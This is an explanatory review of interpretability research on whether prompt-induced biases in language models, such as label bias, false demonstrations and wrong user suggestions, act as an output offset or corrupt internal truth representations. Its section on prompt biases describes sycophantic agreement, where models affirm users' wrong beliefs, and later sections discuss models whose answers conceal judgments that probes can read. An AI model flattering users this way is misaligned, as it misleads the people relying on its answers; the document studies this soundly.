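# Whether prompt-induced biases in language models arise at the output or in internal representations of truth

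## What a prompt can bias, and where in a model the bias could enter

Prompt-induced bias is a systematic shift in a language model's answers caused by a feature of the prompt that has no bearing on whether the answer is true. For example, almost any current language model answers YES when asked only "Is copper a metal? Answer YES or NO." The same model may answer NO if the question follows a dozen worked examples with wrong answers ("Is an oak a tree? NO. Is a salmon a mineral? YES."), even though the examples contain no information about copper. The examples may have changed the model's internal judgment of the claim, or only how the model expresses that judgment in its answer.

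Where the bias enters determines what a repair would have to do. If the examples in the prompt leave the model's judgment of what is true intact, anyone who can read its scores or internal states could still recover the right answer. If the examples change the judgment itself, there may be no correct answer left to recover. Telling these cases apart requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers have only for models with openly released weights. Most of the experiments use fairly small models of this kind, and it is unclear whether their results carry over to the strongest commercial systems.

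### The biases in question

Label bias is a preference for one answer word or option letter whatever the question. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) trace some of it to common token bias, the tendency of models to favour words that occur often in their training text. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) distinguish a preference for a letter, such as A, whatever text stands beside it, from a preference for a position in the list, such as first or last.

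Zhao and colleagues also describe recency bias, a tendency to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt. Another bias they list is a preference for whichever answer occurs most often among the examples.

The copper prompt is of a different kind. It contains false demonstrations, which are worked examples with wrong labels, and the model imitates the errors. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) build such prompts by permuting the labels, so that every input of a given class within a prompt has the same wrong label.

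A prompt can also bias a model toward agreeing with a suggested answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophantic agreement as a tendency to affirm a user's stated beliefs too readily, which often makes answers less accurate. If a user writes "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and the model gives 5, the agreement is sycophantic. If the user writes 6 and the model gives 6, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) classes the reply as genuine agreement, although both replies repeat the user's answer. Newer models still have this problem. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of every configuration.

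A preference for the letter A, or for the last example's label, pushes the answer to every question the same way. Flipped examples instead push each question toward its own wrong answer, such as NO for the copper question and YES for "Is granite a plant?" To flip answers consistently, a model needs an internal signal that separates true claims from false ones, or at least one that correlates with truth, such as resemblance to particular examples. So there is reason to suspect, even before any measurement, that such a signal survives somewhere in the model. A wrong suggestion gives no such reason, because the model can copy it without judging the claim.

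### From the prompt to the answer

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, breaks the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It starts out holding little more than the token's identity, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A layer's output stays in that sum until a later layer cancels it.

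A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give every earlier position, then adds a weighted mixture of the information from those positions to the stream at the current position. Its feed-forward components transform the information at each position separately. The model's answer about copper comes from the stream at the last position of the prompt, and the misleading NO after the oak question is many positions earlier, so it can affect the answer only through attention heads. This effect can be indirect. A head may carry over a summary of the examples, which later feed-forward components then use to make NO more likely.

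The readout follows the last layer. The model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, a fixed matrix with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. This produces one score per token, called a logit, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities.

For a YES/NO question only two of those scores matter. Write h for the final, normalised vector at the last position and u for the difference between the two answer tokens' readout vectors, u = w(YES) − w(NO). The difference between the two logits is the margin:

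m = u · h

The margin m reduces the final state h to a single number, which measures how far h points toward YES. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, call this reduction a readout bottleneck. If the model has to choose one of the two words, the sign of m determines the answer, and nothing else in h affects it. A model that writes freely can also produce neither word, and the margin then no longer describes its behaviour.

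The margin m is also the log-odds of YES against NO. Softmax probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, so the ratio of P(YES) to P(NO) is e^m, and the probability of YES, counting only these two words, is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). A margin of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a margin of 2.20 to 0.9.

The final vector is a sum, so the margin is also a sum, up to the rescaling in the normalisation step. Each head and feed-forward component contributes the projection of its output onto u. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents this decomposition as direct logit attribution. Researchers can use it to measure which components moved the answer toward NO, and by how much.

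The readout's weights, and therefore u, are the same under every prompt, so a misleading example can change only h. A bias "at the readout" then means that the final states still separate true from false claims along u but have shifted as a group toward one of the two answers.

### Offset and ranking

If a prompt adds the same vector c to the final state of every question, the new margin is u · (h + c) = m + u · c, so every margin shifts by the same offset, u · c. Zheng and colleagues similarly assume that the observed probability of an option letter is proportional to a prior for the letter times a debiased belief about the option's content. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum in which the log of the prior is an offset. The vector c could arise before the last layer, for example from an early attention head that adds the same push toward NO to every question.

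A small example shows why the distinction between an offset and other changes matters. It has three claims, the first two true and the third false. Under a neutral prompt, the model's credences (its degrees of belief between 0 and 1) are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, which correspond to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of 2.20, 0.85 and −0.85. The example compares two misleading prompts, one that subtracts 2 from every log-odds and one whose effect depends on the claim.

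| Claim | Neutral prompt: log-odds (credence) | Offset of −2: log-odds (credence) | Content-dependent change: log-odds (credence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, true | 2.20 (0.90) | 0.20 (0.55) | −1.0 (0.27) |
| 2, true | 0.85 (0.70) | −1.15 (0.24) | 0.85 (0.70) |
| 3, false | −0.85 (0.30) | −2.85 (0.055) | 1.0 (0.73) |

The offset flips one answer, because claim 2 drops below 0.5 and gets a NO. The order of the claims doesn't change, and adding 2 to each margin, or equivalently moving the decision threshold from 0 to −2, restores all the original answers. This single number would work equally well for claims not used to choose it, provided the prompt gives them the same offset.

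The content-dependent change lowers claim 1 by 3.20, leaves claim 2 unchanged and raises claim 3 by 1.85. The false claim then has the highest credence. Any threshold low enough to accept both true claims also accepts the false one, so no threshold gets all three answers right. The best threshold produces a YES for every claim, which is right for two of the three but uses no information about the claims.

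The usual summary of a ranking is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct acceptances against false ones as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. Since only the order counts, the AUC in the example is 1 under both the neutral prompt and the offset. Under the content-dependent change it falls to 0, because both true claims score below the false one. When the AUC is far below 0.5, the score still separates true claims from false ones, but with the sign reversed. This might happen if the model had learned from flipped examples that NO now stands for yes.

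Ordinary accuracy depends on both how well a model ranks the claims and its offset. When the offset is large compared with the spread of the margins, all the margins fall on the same side of the threshold, and a model that ranks the claims well can still score exactly at chance on a balanced test. Villuri and colleagues therefore express the offset in standard deviations of the margin, which makes it comparable across models and prompts.

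Accuracy can also be computed so that the offset doesn't affect it. On a balanced dataset, with as many true claims as false ones, Halawi and colleagues count an answer as chosen when its probability exceeds its median over the dataset. (With k possible answers, the threshold is the (k − 1)/k quantile, so with four answers each one is "chosen" for the top quarter of the items.) A fourth claim, which is false and has a neutral log-odds of −2.20, balances the example. Under the offset of −2, the four probabilities of YES are 0.55, 0.24, 0.055 and 0.015. Their median is about 0.15, and both true claims lie above it, so accuracy rises from 75% with the usual threshold of 0.5 to 100% with the corrected one. Under the content-dependent change, with the fourth claim left at 0.10, the median is about 0.49. Claims 2 and 3 lie above it, so the corrected accuracy is 50%, which is chance.

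A fall in threshold-corrected accuracy is therefore better evidence of a damaged ranking than a fall in ordinary accuracy. But the median removes only an offset that all the items share. If each question comes with its own random set of examples, the offset may differ between questions, and one median for the whole dataset cannot remove those differences.

Researchers often call this sort of correction "calibration", which can mislead because the word also has a statistical sense. In that sense, a calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports a confidence of 0.7. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the two senses and compare their correction to zeroing a weighing scale. Correcting the threshold can make every answer correct without making the model's probabilities reliable.

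### Reading the intermediate layers

The margin describes the end of the computation. Two methods look at what came before it.

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020), applies the model's own readout to an intermediate layer. The model computes its logits from the vector after the last layer. The lens instead takes the vector h(ℓ) after an earlier layer ℓ and computes W · norm(h(ℓ)), with the same unembedding matrix W. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the prediction the model would make if nothing more entered the residual stream. Repeating this at every layer gives a sequence of margins for each question, which shows at which layer the true claims first rank highest and whether they still do in later layers.

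The lens works to the extent that all layers use the same coordinates. Additive updates encourage this, since each layer changes the running vector a little and passes the rest along, but they don't guarantee it. The lens's output in early layers often looks like nonsense, and on some models the lens performs poorly in general. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) adds a learned translation for each layer before the readout. A more recent variant, the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimates how a change at a given layer affects the final vectors on average over a thousand prompts, and uses that average as the translation. A correct answer in the middle layers is good evidence that the model had computed something useful by then, but the absence of one may only mean that the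 lens used the wrong coordinates.

To build a probe, which does not rely on the readout, a researcher collects internal states for claims whose truth is known and fits a small classifier to them, usually a logistic regression with score w · h(ℓ) + b. If true and false claims separate along w, then w is a truth direction, at least for claims like those in the training set. Halawi and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed easily. Internal states have so many dimensions that a classifier can often find the right answer in them whether or not the model uses it. Success with the logit lens is stronger evidence, because it shows that the answer lies along a direction the model later reads from. It also implies that a probe could succeed, whereas a probe's success does not imply that the logit lens would.

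A researcher studying a misleading prompt can either refit the probe under each prompt or fit it once under neutral prompts and freeze it. A refitted probe can find a new direction each time, so its success shows that the information is still present in some form. A frozen probe is a stricter test of whether the original direction still separates true claims from false ones. As with the margin, if the prompt moves all the states by a constant vector, every probe score shifts by the same amount. The frozen probe's accuracy can then collapse while its AUC stays the same, so AUC is the better measure.

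### Three places where the bias could enter

The bias could enter at the readout, in the later layers, or in the representation of truth itself. If it enters at the readout, the prompt shifts the final states along u by roughly the same amount for every question, so the threshold at zero is in the wrong place. If it enters in the later layers, the middle layers already carry the correct answer in a form the readout could use, but later components override it, for instance by copying a wrong label from the examples. If it enters in the truth representation, the internal states no longer separate true from false claims as they did without the misleading prompt. In the example, the offset of −2 corresponds to the readout account, while the content-dependent change could come from either of the other two.

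Each account predicts a different pattern when the same claims appear under a neutral and a misleading prompt.

| Where the bias enters | Ranking by the final margin | Decoding from the middle layers | Frozen truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | Stays the same; one new threshold restores the answers | Correct ranking, which lasts through to the final layer | AUC stays the same |
| Later layers | Worse or reversed; no threshold restores it | Correct ranking in the middle, which then deteriorates | AUC stays the same in the middle layers and may survive to the end |
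| Truth representation | Worse or reversed | No correct ranking at any layer | AUC falls in layers where the probe used to work |

The final margin alone can support or exclude the readout account, but it cannot distinguish between the other two. Comparing it with a probe helps. When the answers are uninformative, Villuri and colleagues distinguish miscalibration (the margin ranks well), concealment (a probe ranks well and the margin does not) and absence (neither does). However, concealment covers both a late override and a judgment that never lined up with the readout direction. Layer-by-layer decoding can separate these cases. If there is an override, the right answer can be decoded with the logit lens at earlier layers but not at later ones. If the judgment never lined up with the readout direction, the logit lens does not yield the right answer at any layer, even though the probe does.

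The last row of the table is ambiguous because a frozen probe can fail for two reasons. The model may no longer distinguish the claims, or it may now distinguish them along a different direction. A refitted probe would succeed only in the second case. More than one account can also be true at once. A prompt full of flipped examples that all end in NO could both shift every margin toward NO and reverse the ranking, and correcting the threshold would then recover only part of the loss.

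## The view that the bias is a shifted threshold at the output

If a misleading prompt shifts every margin by the same amount, the model's judgment is intact and subtracting that amount restores its answers. This is the oldest and most optimistic of the three accounts. Its best evidence comes from a 2026 experiment by Villuri and colleagues, in which a small model gives the same answer 1,200 times in a row while its scores still separate valid conclusions from invalid ones.

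### Contextual calibration

The idea goes back to a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues, who could see GPT-3's output probabilities but not its internal states. They found that reordering four worked examples in a film-review prompt could move a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy from 54% to 93%. On one such prompt, the model labeled far too many reviews positive. Raising the threshold for a positive label from 0.5 to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94%, so the scores must already have placed the reviews in nearly the right order.

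Finding the 0.68 took labelled reviews. Contextual calibration, the method they propose, estimates the offset without any labels. It keeps the prompt as it is and puts a content-free input, such as "N/A", where the review would go. An unbiased model has nothing to judge here and should split its probability evenly. In their example GPT-3 gave Positive a probability of 61.8%, which is a log-odds of 0.48. The method then divides each answer's probability by the probability that the same answer received for the content-free input. With two answers, this amounts to subtracting the content-free margin:

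corrected m(x) = m(x) − m("N/A")

A review now counts as positive only if its log-odds exceed 0.48. In practice, Zhao and colleagues average the probabilities over three content-free inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a mask placeholder.

Calibration produced large gains on some tasks but not others. When the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 sorted news stories by topic without any examples, calibration raised its accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%. On a textual entailment task, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy stayed at 57.8%.

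### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues could examine their models' internals. Their test has 600 arguments, made by writing out 30 patterns of logical deduction in each of 20 subject areas. The model receives the premises and a candidate conclusion and must answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. Every argument appears once with its valid conclusion and once with a foil, an invalid conclusion that differs from the valid one by a single edit. Most foils reverse the polarity of the sentence, but a few only swap two phrases and so contain exactly the same words as the valid conclusion.

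Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, answers YES to all 1,200 items, whichever option is listed first, and so scores 50%. But its margin of YES over NO is usually higher on items where YES is correct, with an AUC of 0.887. The mean margin is 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If the margins followed a bell curve, only about two in a million would fall below zero.

Villuri and colleagues correct the bias with a single threshold. They fit it on 29 of the deduction patterns, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this for all 30. The fitted threshold is about 2.93 each time, and it raises accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, also gives 81.0%.

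This is about as much as any threshold could recover if the margins of valid and invalid conclusions form two bell curves of equal width. When the centres of the curves are d standard deviations apart, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the best threshold, halfway between the centres, gives an accuracy of Φ(d/2). An AUC of 0.887 implies d ≈ 1.71 and a best accuracy of about 80%, so the errors that remain after the correction are errors in how the margins rank the conclusions.

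A probe fitted to the states at layer 18 does somewhat better than the margin. On deduction patterns outside its training set, it reaches an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%. Its advantage is 0.076 in this model, 0.010 in Qwen3 4B and 0.008 in Qwen3 8B, and the last two are barely distinguishable from zero. They may still matter for individual items, since the probe correctly classifies 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model gets wrong. So a small part of the judgment does not reach the margin, and that part is smaller in the larger models.

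It is less clear that all of this is a judgment of validity. When Villuri and colleagues gave the model only the candidate conclusion, without the premises, a probe still reached 0.817. Validity can't be judged without the premises, so much of the signal apparently reflects how plausible the conclusion is in itself. Plausibility helps much less with foils that swap the roles of two things. For these, the probe reaches only 0.592 without the premises but 0.915 with them, so the model does use the premises. This control concerns the probe, and the margin may mix plausibility and validity in different proportions.

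Worked examples have much the same effect as the fitted threshold. Four correctly labelled examples in the prompt moved the mean margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUC hardly changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after, on the 1,120 items in this comparison). The rank correlation between the margins with and without the examples was 0.79. A pure offset would give a correlation of 1, so the examples also reordered some items, but with little net effect on how well the margins ranked them. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins could achieve, so reasoning must also improve the ranking.

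### Telling a bad threshold from a missing judgment

When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes by comparing the margin with a probe. These regimes also differ in what could fix the answers.

| Regime | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What would repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | One new threshold, or a prompt that recentres the margins |
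| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Only a method that reads the internal states |
| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing, because there is no verdict to recover |

By this test Qwen3-0.6B is mostly miscalibrated on the logic items, with a little concealment on top.

To check that the test can also come out negative, Villuri and colleagues built a task in which an ant makes a series of moves on a grid and the model judges a statement about where it ends up. Each false position is the true end point of some other path, so a probe that sees only the statement scores exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answers YES to everything. On paths of four to six steps, the margin scores 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so the signal counts as absent. On paths of two or three steps, they score 0.587 and 0.704, so the model works out some of the end points, but the margin reflects only part of this information. A 1.7-billion-parameter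 model behaves more like the logic case. Its accuracy is 52.5% and its margin AUC is 0.799, and correcting the threshold raises accuracy to 70.9%.

"Absent" means only that linear probes found nothing. A more flexible classifier might find something they missed, but it might do so by solving the task itself instead of reading the model's solution from its states.

### Does accuracy follow the offset across prompts?

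Because a bias toward YES in one small model under one prompt would be weak evidence, Villuri and colleagues gave the logic items to five models from three families. They combined three phrasings of the question, four sets of answer words and two orders of the options, for a total of 120 configurations across the models. In the 90 configurations with meaningful answer words, accuracy tended to be lower when the offset (the distance of the mean margin from zero, in standard deviations) was larger, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.93. When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance, however well the model ranked the items.

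Because the answer is just the sign of the margin, a large enough offset has to push accuracy toward 50%, which raises the worry that the argument is circular. The authors reply that some prompts could also have damaged the ranking, in which case the margin AUC would have moved along with accuracy. In each model, the AUC's spread across prompts was two to eight times smaller than the spread in accuracy. For Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy ran from 87% to 92% while the AUC stayed between 0.954 and 0.968.

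This reply is mostly right, but the AUC comparison makes it look stronger than it is. AUC values bunch up near 1, so a small difference in AUC can correspond to a larger difference in achievable accuracy. Under the two-bell-curve formula, AUCs of 0.954 and 0.968 correspond to best accuracies of about 88% and 90.5%, so differences in ranking could account for roughly half of Phi's five points. The effect of the correction is more convincing, because giving each prompt its own threshold reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts in the 4B model from 10.7 points to 2.2.

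A threshold fitted for one phrasing carries over only partly to another. For the 0.6B model, it gives 77% to 83% when the two phrasings have similar offsets and 63% to 75% when the offsets differ by two standard deviations. The model's ranking seems to stay the same across prompts while the offset changes. Human-preference training does not appear to cause the offset, because the 0.6B model already has an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before any instruction tuning.

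### Rankings that come out reversed

The other 30 configurations use arbitrary symbols as answers, for example "B" if the conclusion follows and "A" if it doesn't. With these symbols, the larger models sometimes rank the items backwards. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin AUC is 0.03, so an invalid conclusion outscores a valid one in 97% of pairs. No offset can change this ranking, and accuracy stays at about 50% after the correction. Reversing the margin's sign would work, but it requires already knowing that the sign is wrong. Villuri and colleagues regard this as a failure to connect the verdict to the right symbol. It falls outside their three regimes because the margin is informative but ranks the items backwards.

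Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, raises the same objection using a different task. He asked six families of open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' own scores often ranked them in the wrong order, which a misplaced threshold cannot cause. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B on newspaper texts, the sensitivity he reports corresponds to an AUC of about 0.24, below the chance level of 0.5.

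A model with reversed scores may have a wrong idea of what AI writing looks like, rather than having the right verdict somewhere and misreporting it. On short chat messages, Laubrock found that most of the post-trained models took long words and low readability as signs of AI, although the AI messages in his set differed from the human ones in other ways. A probe trained with the correct labels can pick up the real differences whether or not the model associates them with AI. Correct examples helped on these messages too, but by changing the ranking. With 16 of them in the prompt, sensitivity rose reliably in 8 of 11 model conditions.

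His second task concerns truth directly, using simple negated factual statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes decoded the statements' truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. Later training corrected the answers. A wrong stereotype is a less natural explanation for this result, and a shifted threshold does not explain it.

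Laubrock finds that offsets are real and easy to produce. The base version of OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, labeled 89% of the chat messages as AI when the two options were in one order and none of them when the order was reversed. Its ranking of the messages, averaged over both orders, was close to chance. A prompt can therefore shift answers almost completely from one option to the other in a model whose scores contain no usable judgment, so the shift alone doesn't show whether any usable judgment remains.

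Some offsets are also correct. If a prompt truthfully states that 80% of the texts come from an AI, a good judge should lean toward "AI" on every text. Between a stated share of 20% and one of 80%, an ideal judge's log-odds should rise by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

for each text. Base models moved by less than this and most post-trained models by more, while their ranking stayed approximately the same. An offset is a bias only when whatever caused it has no bearing on the answer.

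### Why content-free inputs gave the wrong offset

On the logic items, contextual calibration brought Qwen3-0.6B only to 55.9%, against 81.0% for the fitted threshold. A single number could remove the offset, but "N/A" and similar inputs gave a wrong estimate of it. The estimate varied by two standard deviations depending on which placeholder Villuri and colleagues used. They conclude that the offset depends on the presence of real content.

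*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) had already described a likely reason. In a task with two texts, such as a question and a sentence that may answer it, filling both slots with "N/A" makes the texts identical, so a model may well predict that the second follows from the first. Because the input is supposed to have no content, the method wrongly counts this prediction as bias. Using strings of random words instead did not solve the problem. The same error should arise with the logic items, which also test whether one text follows from others.

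Zhou and colleagues propose estimating the offset from real inputs instead. Their method averages the model's scores over a batch of unlabelled test items and subtracts the average. With two answers and scores in log form, the corrected margin is m(x) minus the mean margin of the batch. The method assumes that the batch contains roughly equal numbers of true and false claims. If 90% of the claims are true, a good model should have a high mean margin, and subtracting it would change some correct YES answers to NO.

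*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, by Guo and Yuan (2026), provides a larger-scale comparison using five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Two are ordinary language models, and three are diffusion models, which fill in masked positions over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Each prompt contains correctly labelled examples, and the prompts differ mainly in the two words used as labels. Some pairs make a model give the same label to almost every input. With "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" for all 200 inputs in the standard eight-example prompt. With "strong" and "weak", all five used both labels in roughly equal numbers.

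For prompts with eight examples, Guo and Yuan found 45 combinations of model and label pair that had collapsed in this way. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of them. Subtracting the batch mean restored a balanced mix of answers in all 45 and accuracy in 36. The 36 restored accuracies are the real evidence of a bias that does not depend on the input, since random scores would stay at chance. Guo and Yuan treat the restored balance in all 45 as the mark of such a bias, but almost any set of scores, even random ones, splits roughly in half around its own mean. Of the nine combinations where subtracting the mean did not restore accuracy, contextual calibration repaired one, and none of the corrections that Guo and Yuan compared repaired the other eight.

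Their data also show when correcting with a content-free input can work. They measured the offset on that input as a share of the mean margin on real inputs. Among the most severe collapses, the correction never worked when this share was below 55% (0 of 18 cases), and it worked in four of the five cases where the share was 80% or more. So in many prompts, much of the offset appears only when the input contains something to judge.

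### Where in the network the label preference appears

Guo and Yuan also applied the logit lens to three of their models. In Llama-3 and the diffusion model iLLaDA, the difference between the two labels' logits stays near zero through the middle layers and becomes large only near the end, peaking in layers 29 to 32 of 32. This fits the readout account well, because the preference for one label appears only in the final layers and is much the same for every input.

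A difference near zero in the middle layers could also result from the logit lens failing there. LLaDA-Base, another of the diffusion models, does not fit the pattern. For several label pairs, including "circle" and "square", its difference is already large at layer 0, before any layer has processed the prompt. A preference built into the token vectors can act as an offset, as can one added at the end, so the repair may be the same even though the bias has a different origin. The lens also does not identify which heads or feed-forward components are responsible, so other researchers have tried switching components off.

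Even with no examples in the prompt, the models favored the label they collapsed to once examples were added in 33 of the 45 collapsed combinations counted across all prompt lengths. Word frequency explains this poorly. Where one label was at least two and a half times as common as the other, the models collapsed to the more common one in only 7 of 14 cases.

### Answers longer than one token

The answers discussed so far were single words, each with a single score. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (Yan, Wang and Pan, 2026) scores answers as whole strings. It determines whether a model chooses "true", "false" or "unknown" by adding up the log-probabilities of every token in each answer, including a closing tag. On a synthetic logic test with unfamiliar vocabulary, Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 items.

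With three answers, the correction needs two offsets. Yan and colleagues choose them so that the model gives each answer about a third of the time on a set of unlabelled items. For one item whose correct answer is "true", the raw scores were −5.89 for "true", −6.18 for "false" and −3.49 for "unknown". The correction adds 3.25 to the score for "true" and 1.55 to the score for "false", giving −2.64 and −4.63, so "true" replaces "unknown" as the highest-scoring answer. On the whole test, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 60.2%, and offsets fitted on 25 items gave 58.0% on average.

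Balancing the answers could not produce this gain alone. The test has equal numbers of the three labels, so a balanced but random set of answers would be right only a third of the time. Yan and colleagues checked this by shuffling the corrected answers among the items. On items from ProofWriter (a set of deduction problems in plain English) that a simple word-counting classifier gets wrong, the 9B model's corrected answers were right 65% of the time, about 30 percentage points above the shuffled ones.

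Even so, the case for a late loss of good judgments is weaker than the 999 identical answers make it look. On the synthetic test, the 9B model's uncorrected label logits at the start of the answer already gave 57.4%. Most of what the offsets recovered there had been lost only in scoring the whole string. That loss matters to people who run benchmarks, but it isn't a fault in the state from which the model starts its answer. A probe on that same state reached 83.0%, and no global offset closes the remaining gap of about 23 points. Yan and colleagues attribute this gap to distortions that vary from item to item.

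The repair also doesn't work for every model. With offsets fitted in the same way, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 33.3% to 47.7%, while that of the older Pythia-12B stayed at about a third. Pythia's scores may have contained no information about the correct answers to recover. All the test sets are balanced, and the method relies on knowing that.

### How far this reaches

The logic and maze experiments use synthetic tasks and stop at 8 billion parameters. In the logic task, the offset shrinks quickly with size. Under the standard prompt, 46.5% of the 4B model's margins and 53.1% of the 8B model's are positive, close to the correct 50%. The 8B model has a different problem, which is that 113 of its 1,200 freely written responses contain neither YES nor NO. This lowers its accuracy to 84.8%, whereas applying a fitted threshold to its margins gives 94.2%.

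Threshold problems may persist in large models. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested 44 open models of up to 70 billion parameters on whether an action is sensible, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. They measured how well each model distinguishes good actions from bad ones separately from its threshold, meaning how readily it answers Yes. Discrimination improved with size within model families, but size did not determine the threshold. Of two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, one leaned toward Yes and the other toward No. Dong and colleagues also asked the questions in reverse ("Is using the tool a mistake?") and found that in four of the 16 models they tested this way, the reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word No. The experiment covers judgments about actions and does not test whether a misleading prompt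 leaves a judgment of truth intact.

The evidence from commercial models is only suggestive, and it relies partly on stated confidence, a much less direct measure than a logit. In pilot work, Laubrock asked four of these models to identify AI-written chat messages, and none identified more than 16% of them. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings nevertheless separated AI messages from human ones with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, as a badly placed threshold would predict. The ratings from GPT-5.4-mini, the smallest model, had an AUC of only 0.20 to 0.34, which no threshold can explain.

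The experiments are also limited, for models of any size, by the prompts they use, which change the wording, the order of the options or the label words. Any examples they include are labelled by a consistent and correct rule. The prompts do not assert falsehoods, as a user's wrong suggestion or a set of false demonstrations does, and there is no reason to expect prompts that do so to shift every item in the same way.

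## The view that later layers override a correct earlier answer

False demonstrations and wrong suggestions push each question toward its own wrong answer, so no single threshold can undo that. On the override account, the model's middle layers still arrive at the correct answer, but later layers replace it with the one the prompt favours. The evidence is fairly good for false demonstrations, although the late layers cause only part of the effect. It is weaker for suggested answers, because the suggestion seems to act before the model arrives at any answer.

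### False demonstrations and the critical layer

Halawi and colleagues proposed this account in 2023. Because language models often classify texts well without any examples, the researchers conjectured that a model whose prompt contains wrongly labeled examples still works out the right label and then imitates the wrong ones. They tested 11 open models, with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, on 14 text classification datasets, with tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and sorting news stories by topic. For each model and dataset, they drew 1,000 prompts, each with its own examples, and compared correct labels with permuted ones.

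In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with 40 examples with permuted labels than with 40 correct ones. The gap was 15 points when the labels were random and 12 points when half were correct.

A constant preference for one label cannot explain this loss, because the accuracies are already threshold-corrected, so the damage must depend on the content of the input. The errors confirm this. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J moved toward the wrong label that the permutation assigns to the input's class, rather than picking wrong labels at random as a confused model would. After 40 examples, it chose that label twice as often as it did with none. The correction does not remove offsets that differ from prompt to prompt, but these would not favor the permuted label of the input's own class.

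Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to see what each model would answer at every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and with permuted examples. After a certain depth, which they call the critical layer, accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with permuted ones. In GPT-J this split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets, and in Llama-2-7B it came between layers 13 and 17. Answers taken from GPT-J after layer 16 were more accurate than the full model's on all but one dataset, and answers taken from Llama-2-7B after layer 19 were more accurate on all 14. Halawi and colleagues call this effect overthinking and also found it in instruction-tuned models.

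### How much of the damage comes late

If late layers override a correct earlier answer, removing them should restore the accuracy the model has when given correct examples. Halawi and colleagues report average accuracies for three models.

| Model | Layers used | Permuted labels (%) | Correct labels (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | All | 37.42 | 65.54 | 28.12 |
| GPT-J (6B) | First 16 | 47.72 | 64.00 | 16.28 |
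| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | All | 41.97 | 54.19 | 12.22 |
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | First 30 | 44.63 | 53.68 | 9.05 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | All | 45.19 | 61.68 | 16.49 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | First 32 | 46.06 | 62.15 | 16.09 |

Removing GPT-J's late layers raises its accuracy with permuted labels by 10.3 points. The shortened model scores 64.00% with correct labels, so the gap between correct and permuted labels shrinks from 28.12 points to 16.28 but does not close. GPT-NeoX gains less than one point, which is within the standard error of about 1.5 points. The late layers matter most in GPT-J, which also has the largest gap.

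The choice of exit layer explains some of this. Halawi and colleagues define the critical layer as the one where the gap first reaches half its final size. Layer 16 lies just after it, so more than half of the gap is already there when the shortened model answers. An earlier exit would avoid more of the damage, but the answer would also be less complete. In GPT-J, then, the late layers at most partly override a correct answer, because the false examples start to do harm while the answer is still forming and the late layers add to it.

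Part of the remaining gap reflects missing help rather than harm. Correct examples help a model by showing it the task, and a model with permuted examples lacks that help at every depth. A prompt with no examples would be the fairest comparison. False labels also don't account for all of the gains from an early exit. Halawi and colleagues report that stopping at the critical layer improves accuracy on most datasets even when the examples are correct, although GPT-J loses 1.5 points on average when it stops at layer 16.

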